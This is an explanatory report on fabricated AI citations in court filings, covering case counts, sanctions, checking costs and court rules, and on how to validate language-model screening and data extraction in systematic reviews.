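The ruling came on 22 June, 113 days after the filing. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records a $5,000 penalty for the two lawyers and their firm, who also had to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. Castel found bad faith mainly in what the lawyers did after the first warning, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had owned up in March.

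The judge attached the false decision, Varghese, to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, then copied its full text into their databases, with links from its citations to other false cases. Within days, both services replaced the text with an image.

### What the count includes

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began the database in April 2025. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

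Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin also includes a few decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total is not a count of false citations, because one filing can contain many, or of sanctions, because many entries record only a warning. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, describes a foreclosure appeal with 23 false citations. The borrower's lawyer cited six nonexistent cases in his opening brief and more when he defended himself.

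The true number of filings with false citations must be higher than Charlotin's count, which includes a case only if somebody notices the error, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. At the start of June 2026 he had listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had attached a warning about false citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797, so at least two of the three lists were incomplete. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October, including suspected ones.

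*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, reports one known US case of AI hallucination for every 41,000 lawsuits filed since the start of 2023. This ratio is a poor estimate of the risk in a given brief, because many lawsuits end before anyone files a legal argument and nobody knows how many filings used AI.

The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 decisions for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models, but part of it comes from delays in adding decisions to the database. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases date from October or later, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The third-quarter figure will probably rise as well. A shift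 towards errors that are harder to notice would also reduce the count. In February, Elrod (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem had got worse and now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases.

### Who files them

People without a lawyer account for most of the US cases. The table uses counts from Charlotin's database, as reported in Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026).

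| US cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 524 | 668 |
| People without a lawyer | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges | 4 | 4 |
| Experts | 4 | 2 |
| Cases with a monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
| Referrals to disciplinary bodies | 59 | 21 |

By October, Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people without a lawyer and 587 for lawyers, again a split of about 60 to 40.

Courts imposed a monetary sanction in 19 per cent of the 2025 cases in the table and 9 per cent of the 2026 cases, while referrals fell from 11 to 3 per cent. These falls are evidence against Langham's view that the sanctions are a sign that judges have lost patience. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to sanctions, so the real fall is probably smaller.

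Lawyers in small practices appear most often in these cases. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn) covers 114 US cases up to October 2025 that involved lawyers or their staff. Half of the 129 firms and offices were lawyers working alone, and another 40 per cent had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms make up much of the American legal profession, so these figures don't prove that their lawyers are more careless. Large firms also make these mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known firms, for example, apologised in April for a filing with invented citations (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

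### Why a misdescribed case takes longest to check

Charlotin classifies the errors in a filing by type, including invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases, and many filings contain more than one type. His entry for Mata lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Langham reports that most entries involve invented cases, but the 21 faults the court listed in Fletcher included none. Sixteen were false quotations and five were misstatements of law or fact.

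A real case, like a real article, usually turns up in the first search. If the volume and page don't lead to a case with the right name, the checker has to consider innocent explanations, such as a typing error or a decision missing from the database. When Schwartz couldn't find Varghese, he thought it might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access.

The details of a false citation can also mislead. The page cited for Varghese falls within a real decision by another court. Elrod notes that one of the three judges named on the Varghese opinion, who normally sits on the Fifth Circuit, sometimes sits as a visitor on the court that supposedly decided the case, so his name does not show that the case is fake. Checking each detail takes another search, and in Mata the checking went as far as a court clerk's records.

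Another citation in Mata, to Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, combines the name of a real 1996 Supreme Court decision with the volume, page and court of a different case. A checker who finds the real Zicherman still has to read it to learn that it doesn't discuss bankruptcy.

Once the checker has the full text, a search for the exact words will usually settle whether a quotation is false. Checking a real case cited for the wrong point can take much longer. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a case passes an ordinary citation search, and that a quick skim may show that it concerns a related area of law. The checker has to read the decision closely, since the support could be anywhere in it, and then decide whether a lawyer could fairly read it as supporting the point. One decision the court listed in Fletcher had been cited for the idea that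 official fraud documents create a presumption in a party's favour, but the judges could not find that idea in it.

A partial correction makes the remaining error harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. A checker can then no longer find the error by searching for the quoted words. According to Vaquill, a lawyer in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky deleted false cases but kept the statements they had supported, and the court called this a cover-up.

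Some false statements are about the evidence rather than the law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal. Checkers can't verify testimony in a citation database, so they have to go through the trial record.

### What the checking costs

Judges complain that false citations keep them from other work. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes a Texas judge in one of the country's busiest federal courts, who wrote that she had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations. In New York, a magistrate judge researched the law on lawyers' misconduct when he should have been settling a routine point of procedure, because one motion cited five nonexistent cases.

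Dishonest explanations give courts more to check. The lawyer in Fletcher told the Fifth Circuit that her false quotations came from summaries in public databases. The court searched three websites' summaries of the cited cases and found none of the quotations. It concluded that she had used AI to write most or all of the brief and had checked nothing, and it ordered her to pay $2,500. The court said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more honest.

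Courts don't bill for their time, so the best available measure of the cost of finding false citations is what courts order lawyers to pay their opponents. Bloomberg Government reports that a court in Illinois ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that found their false citations. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who relied on false cases and holdings in three filings in Massachusetts. The judge removed him from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' legal costs. These sums can include the cost of arguing about the sanction, so they can overstate the cost of the search itself.

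Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 US entries for lawyers included a sum of money. The median was $3,000, and the highest was $110,204, in Couvrette. Some of these sums are fines and others are payments to opponents.

Checking may need to continue after the first false citations are reported, as it did in the New York case Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue. Two toy companies had sued a group of online sellers. Joel MacMull, who represented one of the sellers, wrote to the court about false citations in a brief filed for another, Affable. Judge Failla replied that she was "dismayed". Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* (2025) reports that MacMull had to write again in August 2025 about a newer brief, and that Affable's lawyer apologised for what he called a clerical error.

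In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost because of its lawyer's conduct and not on the merits of its defence. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* describes her 33-page order, which covers three separate instances of invented cases or misattributed quotations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remaining remedy may be to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

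In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case over those citations, so the lawyer is very probably Affable's. He had given the other lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money themselves. If this is Affable's case, they spent more than a year reporting the errors and then trying to recover what that work had cost them.

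### When opponents and judges make the same mistake

Opposing lawyers are less likely to catch false citations if they also rely on AI, and the court may then be the only one checking. *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case in June 2026 after learning that both sides had used AI to argue it. Courts sometimes have to check citations themselves in ordinary cases too. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the court itself found the false authorities in a brief. The court imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared a third, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

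Judges have also made these errors in their rulings. Langham's figures include eight US cases in which the judge was responsible, four in 2025 and four in the first seven months of 2026. Bloomberg Government reports that Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticised two judges for faulty rulings. Such cases are few, but a false citation in a ruling can do more harm than one in a brief. A court can withdraw and correct the ruling, but until then the parties have to obey it, and other lawyers may cite it as genuine law.

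### Automatic lookup and legal research tools

Software can do the first part of the check. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit. One looks up a single citation and opens the matching case, if there is one. Another, for developers, compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the project's collection and flags those it can't find. As with scholarly databases, the collection may lack a real case, so a person has to check each flagged citation.

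Neither tool checks whether a case supports the argument. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, can show that a higher court has overturned it. Hicks leaves the comparison between the case and the claim to "a careful read".

Specialist legal research tools search real case law before they write an answer, which should reduce fabrication. Such tools still gave false answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that UNC Law Library cites. Pfefferkorn lists products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters among those tested. Both companies now sell newer tools, so those rates may not apply to current products.

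More recent evidence shows that the problem persists but doesn't include a comparable rate. Vaquill found that 117 of the 587 US entries for lawyers name a tool, and that roughly 30 to 40 of those name one sold to lawyers. We can't turn these counts into an error rate without knowing how many lawyers use each product. Hicks describes new research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases they cited were real, so checking only whether the cases existed wouldn't have caught these errors.

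### Whether existing duties are enough

Many judges and lawyers think courts need no special rule for AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a document, with or without a lawyer, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The Fifth Circuit once drafted a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the 13 public comments called the rule unnecessary, and the court dropped it and posted a reminder of the existing duty. Calvert quotes an April 2026 ruling by another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, that lawyers must verify their citations "no matter the tools attorneys use".

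The main objection is that these duties usually take effect only after someone else has done the checking. If a lawyer cites an invented case without checking it, the opponent has to search longer and write to the court, and the judge has to search again, order an explanation and hold a hearing. Opponents would read the cited cases anyway, but the longer searches and the hearings are extra work. Penalties don't reliably compensate for this work, because a fine paid to the court, as in Fletcher, gives the opponent nothing.

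Some courts have therefore begun requiring filers to vouch for their citations. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules so that filers must verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. This clearly covers invented cases, but it is less clear whether it covers real cases whose holdings are misdescribed. Vaquill reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a two-year certification requirement on a single firm it had sanctioned.

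Mata is a reason to doubt that requiring lawyers to sign a declaration will change much. LoDuca signed one under penalty of perjury, stating that his filing was true and correct, but he had not looked up any of the cases it cited. Pfefferkorn suggests that every court could require lawyers to declare that they understand AI's faults, but expects some to sign and then file false citations anyway. Florida's wording may work somewhat better because it states exactly what the signer has to check.

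If courts automatically looked up citations when a document arrived, more of the checking would fall to the person filing it. The court could ask that person for a copy of any case the software couldn't find, as the judge in Mata did manually six weeks after the filing. This would help most with people who have no lawyer, since they file most of the known false citations and often can't afford a research service. The lookup wouldn't catch real cases that are misdescribed. To make those easier to catch, courts could require filers to include the passage each citation relies on, so the opponent and the judge could check a paragraph instead of reading the whole decision.

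## Checking AI screening and data extraction in systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study that answers a question and combine the results using a method fixed in advance. The studies come from databases, so fabricated references are rarely the problem. Most of the decisions that can go wrong come before anyone writes the report, and language models now make many of them.

### From search to pooled result

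Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, describe how medical reviewers work. The process often takes more than a year:

1. The team writes a protocol that states the question and which studies will qualify.
2. It searches several databases, which can return tens of thousands of records. A record is usually the title and abstract of one publication.
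3. It screens the titles and abstracts and drops the records that clearly don't qualify.
4. It screens the full text of the rest.
5. It extracts data from each included study, such as group sizes and results, and rates the study's quality.
6. It combines the results, often in a meta-analysis.

Traditionally, two people make each judgement separately and then settle their differences, because one person misses too much. A lone abstract screener has a 13 per cent risk of rejecting a relevant study, according to *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). If two screeners made independent mistakes and the team kept every record that either wanted, it would lose only 1.7 per cent of relevant studies (0.13 × 0.13). The real loss is probably higher, since a vague abstract can mislead both.

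Checking a review's citations won't reveal a wrongly excluded study, because the finished text doesn't mention it. If a screener drops the invented Marsh study because its abstract says only that nurses liked the naps, the review pools Harlow and Osei without Marsh's conflicting result. The published review normally gives the number of records rejected at the abstract stage but doesn't name them, so a checker needs the screening log or a new search to find Marsh.

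### Recall, specificity and work saved

Three measures describe a screening tool:

recall (sensitivity) = relevant records kept ÷ all relevant records

specificity = irrelevant records rejected ÷ all irrelevant records

work saved = records that no person has to read ÷ all records

Specificity is 1 minus the false alarm rate.

Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, and 100 of them (2 per cent) are relevant. A tool with 95 per cent recall and 90 per cent specificity keeps 95 relevant records and 490 irrelevant ones. The reviewers then read 585 records instead of 5,000, which is 88 per cent less work, but they miss the other five relevant records.

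### Validating a tool on 5,000 records

Before the team lets the tool reject records unread, it needs to know the tool's recall on this search. It can screen a random sample of 500 by hand and compare the decisions. The sample will hold about 10 relevant records. If the tool's true recall is r, the chance that it keeps all 10 is r^10, which falls to 5 per cent when r is 0.74. A perfect result therefore shows only that recall is above 74 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The tool could still lose about 23 of the other 90 relevant records. (The rule of three gives a limit of 70 per cent, but it is too rough for so few records.)

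| Relevant records in the sample, none missed | Recall is above | Records to screen by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 500 |
| 20 | 86% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 90% | 1,500 |
| 59 | 95% | 2,950 |

To show that a tool's recall is above 95 per cent, reviewers need to check it against 59 relevant records with no misses. Finding that many means reading more than half of the 5,000 search results. If the tool misses one, they need 93 relevant records, which means reading about 4,650 results.

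These figures apply to the tool's performance on searches of this kind in general. For a claim about only this set of 100 relevant records, checking 39 of them without finding a miss is enough, which means reading about 1,950 records. Sampling only the rejected records doesn't reduce the reading much either. If the tool rejects 4,400 records, the team has to read about 1,730 of them without finding a relevant one to show that no more than five of the 4,400 are relevant.

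Validation requires checking a smaller share of the records when the search is larger. In a search of 50,000 records with the same proportion of relevant ones, 2,950 is only 6 per cent of the total. A team updating an old review also already has relevant studies to test the tool on, although the model may have seen the old review in training.

### How well models screen

The strongest published result is for otto-SR, a workflow built from language models. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening, according to the UBC Wiki. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested otto-SR on 32,357 records from five reviews. The workflow's recall was 96.7 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for graduate-level researchers, and its specificity was 97.9 per cent, compared with their 98.1 per cent. On the 5,000 records, otto-SR would keep about 97 of the 100 relevant ones, and the researchers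 would keep about 82.

The correct answers in this test were the original reviewers' final decisions, so the original teams would have scored 100 per cent. The researchers who missed 18 per cent of studies came to the reviews from outside, and otto-SR reproduced the original decisions better than they did. The 18 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how many studies expert teams miss.

A model may also have seen a published review and its list of included studies during training. Tran and colleagues reduced this risk by testing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on five reviews published after January 2022, too late to be in its training data. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a survey of AI in health economics research, reports that the model had recall between 81 and 97 per cent and specificity between 26 and 80 per cent on 22,665 records. GPT-3.5 is old, so its weaker results don't prove that training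 overlap inflated the results of newer models.

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested AI models on five reviews, at least two of which were still under way. Recall at the abstract stage was 90 to 100 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 77 to 89 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each review had 20 to 70 eligible studies. In a review with 20, even finding all of them shows only that recall is above 86 per cent.

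*Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on a regularly updated ("living") review. The researchers refined their prompts on 1,045 records, then tested them on 11,939 others and on two later updates. GPT-4o kept every study that the review finally included. In one set, it kept as few as 58 per cent of the records that people had kept at the abstract stage, but people later rejected the rest themselves after reading the full text. Recall is therefore best measured against the studies finally included.

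In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) report the least encouraging result. They repeated the searches of 25 recent reviews by Cochrane, an international network known for rigorous medical reviews, and had GPT-5 rank 144,120 abstracts by how likely each was to qualify. The top 15 per cent contained 72 per cent of the 1,123 publications the reviews had included. To find all of them, a person working down the list would have had to read 96 per cent of the abstracts. Sung and colleagues conclude that people must still read every abstract.

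A single badly ranked publication can determine the result of that test. The last one found was a supplementary publication, such as a protocol or a subgroup analysis, and missing it may not matter if the team has the main paper. But 110 of the 535 main papers also ranked outside the top 15 per cent, too many to dismiss as outliers. The study had no human screeners for comparison.

Sung and colleagues also tried ASReview, a program that learns from the reviewer's decisions during screening. On 10 of the reviews, it presented 89 per cent of the included publications within the first 500 abstracts in each, which was at most about 6 per cent of the total. The test stopped at that point, so nobody knows how much further a reviewer would have had to read to find the rest.

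| System | Reviews | Recall | Specificity or work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 5 | 97% | specificity 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 81–97% | specificity 26–80% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5 | 90–100% | work saved 62–97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | the same 5 | 90–100% | work saved 65–97% |
| Qwen 2.5 | the same 5 | 77–89% | work saved 76–99% |
| GPT-4o | 1 living review | 100% | work saved 65–85% |
| GPT-5, top 15% of its ranking | 25 | 72% | work saved 85% |
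| ASReview, first 500 abstracts | 10 | 89% | work saved about 94% |

The model explains only part of this spread. *Faster but Not Truer* reports one study in which GPT-4 had a recall of 96 per cent and another in which it had 42 per cent, and concludes that results vary more between reviews than between models. A tool's good average result on other reviews is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on a new one. But validating the tool on the new review may be impossible. The 25 Cochrane reviews included 45 publications on average, so a typical team could screen everything by hand and still not find the 59 included publications needed for validation.

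### Extraction as a table of small claims

Data extraction turns each study into a row of a table. An entry such as "Osei, number of nurses: 60" is a claim with one source, and it can fail a support check like any other claim. The value may be missing, belong to another group or date, or be in the wrong unit.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing reviews. In one, Anthropic's Claude (versions 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person checked it. In the other, people did all the work. Adjudicators then judged 9,341 entries from 63 studies without knowing which method had produced them.

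| Measure | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Entries correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Available data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Extracted values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The two methods performed about equally well, and both left errors. The AI-assisted method left about 13 wrong entries out of 148 per study, three or four of them major. The comparison used old models, so a current one may well do better.

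Missing values were the most common error with both methods. Other tests showed the same pattern. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), models mostly extracted correct values but left out key information. Task-specific instructions raised the share of information they found by up to 15 per cent. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, which covers a two-year research programme, reports a median accuracy of 100 per cent and a median completeness of 92 per cent. Accuracy was at least 90 per cent for all but two kinds of data.

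Comparing only the filled entries with the paper will miss these omissions, so the checker has to search the paper for anything that belongs in each blank entry. In the two-year programme, extraction was also less complete for studies with non-significant results. If those results are missing from a table more often than favourable ones, the pooled effect will be too large even if every number in the table is right.

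### Errors in the answer key

Researchers usually score a model against data that people extracted, and people make mistakes. Tahmasebi and colleagues estimate that around 15 per cent of human-extracted items contain an error. If the reference data had that many errors, a flawless model would score about 85 per cent. The otto-SR researchers corrected their reference data by having people re-examine the original data without knowing where each value came from. Against the corrected data, otto-SR was right on 93.1 per cent of 4,495 data points, and the people it was compared with were right on 79.7 per cent. Those people did much worse than those in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, so the AI's lead depends heavily on whom it is compared with.

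Answer keys for screening also have gaps. otto-SR repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra 50 must be newer than the original searches, but a test that used the original reviews as its key would have counted any studies they missed as false alarms. otto-SR also wrongly excluded a few studies. The median per review was zero, with an upper quartile of 0.25, which suggests that about nine of the reviews lost none and three lost at least one.

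### What one wrong number can do

Take three invented trials that measured whether naps speed up nurses' reactions, each with 50 nurses who napped and 50 who didn't. Naps made reactions 10 milliseconds faster in the first trial, 1 faster in the second and 2 slower in the third. In every group the standard deviation, which describes how much individual nurses differ, was 20 milliseconds. The simplest kind of meta-analysis weights each trial by its precision:

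weight = 1 ÷ (standard error of the trial's result)²

The three weights are equal, so the pooled effect is 3 milliseconds faster, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 milliseconds slower to 7.5 milliseconds faster. Because the interval includes zero, naps may have no effect.

Now suppose that, for the first trial, the extractor copies the standard error of each group's average (2.8) into the column for the standard deviation (20). This is an easy mistake because papers often print one or the other after a plus-or-minus sign. The software then treats the first trial as far more precise than it was and gives it 50 times the weight of each of the others. The pooled effect becomes a speedup of 9.6 milliseconds, with an interval from 8.5 to 10.7, which looks like firm evidence.

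A random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between trials, is less affected than the simple analysis because it spreads the weight more evenly. Its result moves only from 3.0 to 3.7 milliseconds. Checking the weights is a quick safeguard with either method. In the simple analysis, a third of the nurses now account for 96 per cent of the weight, and a reviewer who notices that will go back to the paper.

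When otto-SR repeated 12 Cochrane reviews, two pooled results became statistically significant and one lost significance. The repeated analyses included new studies as well as re-extracted data, so these changes don't show how often a wrong number alone alters a result.

### Second reviewer, first reviewer or alone

An AI used as a second reviewer rechecks the records that one person has rejected. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, recommend this for rapid reviews, which often rely on a single reviewer to save time. In the earlier example, a lone screener would miss 13 of the 100 relevant records. An AI with 90 per cent recall would recover about 12 of them if its mistakes were independent of the person's. The person would then have to reread every record the AI flagged. These would include about 100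 irrelevant records if the AI had 98 per cent specificity, but about 3,600 if it had the lowest specificity measured for GPT-3.5.

*Trust, validation, and accountability* describes pilot experiments in which AI assistance cut screening time by more than 40 per cent and improved recall by more than 70 per cent. Recall can't exceed 100 per cent, so the people working without AI must have found fewer than 59 per cent of the relevant studies. A careful pair of reviewers would find more than that unaided, so AI would improve their recall much less.

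When AI goes first and a person checks its work, the best measurement of time saved is for data extraction. Gartlehner and colleagues found a median saving of 41 minutes per study, which would be roughly 43 hours for 63 studies, though they had trouble tracking time consistently. A known risk of this arrangement is that people in other experiments accepted most of the wrong answers that a model had explained to them, but the arrangement did not make the results worse in Gartlehner and colleagues' study.

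An AI working alone is much faster. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics*, GPT-4o took 3.5 seconds per abstract, or about 17 minutes for all 294 records. But it judged 52 full-text reports eligible where people included 18, and someone had to check those 52. otto-SR repeated its 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, but pairs of people then examined every discrepancy, so the published results of even the best-known example of full automation depended on human checking.

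Gartlehner and colleagues' statement on rapid reviews gives median error rates of 10 per cent for screening decisions and 14 per cent for extracted data across earlier studies of generative AI. The worst rates were 29 and 31 per cent, respectively. On present evidence, there is a good case for using AI as a second reviewer, and for using it to extract data that a human then checks. Letting AI reject abstracts that no human has read is reasonable only where missing some studies would be acceptable.

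### The RAISE guidance

The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Its aims are endorsed by Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. In these organisations' joint statement, Flemyng and colleagues allow review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour. A person must oversee the work, and the review authors remain responsible for all of it. They must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, with the tool's name, version and date, the evidence that it works, and any financial interest in it. The rapid reviews statement is stricter and rules out fully automating any step.

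The fourth version of RAISE came out in March 2026. Its five grades, which Cochrane reproduces, rate each combination of task and type of tool from acceptable to not acceptable. AI agents that search the literature, for example, are acceptable for early exploration but not for the formal search. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, place screening, data extraction and quality assessment in the grade that requires validation within the review. The review team has to measure the tool's performance on its own material and judge it adequate. Drafting text and translating search queries need only human verification, which means someone reads and corrects the output.

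Thomas and Hair acknowledge that reviewers don't agree on how well a tool must perform. This matters because, in the 5,000-record example, a team could report a perfect result on 500 records as validation even though the tool might be missing a quarter of the relevant studies. Flemyng and colleagues would let a team rely partly on evidence from a similar review, which would avoid much of the hand screening. But if results vary more between reviews than between models, evidence from another review is much weaker than it appears.

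*Reproducibility, Auditability, and the Prompt Dependency Problem* (2026) objects to the evidence behind RAISE. It finds that studies of commercial tools were among the least transparent, reporting little about model versions or instructions, and calls for full disclosure and repeated runs. Some researchers already repeat their tests. For *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, two researchers each ran the same extraction from their own account. Elicit, which sells a review tool, advertises 97 per cent sensitivity and 93 per cent specificity for abstract screening, but a buyer can't tell from those figures how the tool would perform on an unfamiliar subject.

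Cochrane is running a test, CESAR, on 10 to 15 review updates. It compares human-only work with two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and can drop or add tools during the study. In September, Cochrane expected findings later in 2026. Gartlehner discloses in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that RTI International, one of the two institutions he lists, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal financial interest in either tool.

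CESAR stops testing a tool for extraction if the tool finds less than 90 per cent of the data, a limit based on a survey of what users expect of AI. In the earlier study by Gartlehner and colleagues, people working without AI found 86.5 per cent, so human reviewers would fail the test if CESAR measures sensitivity the same way.

The limits for screening are easier to pass. A tool fails if its measured recall is below 80 per cent or if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95 per cent. A tool that kept 8 of 10 relevant records would pass both tests, because its interval reaches 97.5 per cent. With the larger numbers from a dozen reviews, a tool with the same recall would fail. Even then, passing does not show that a tool finds 95 per cent of the relevant studies, because the limits are designed only to rule out bad tools.
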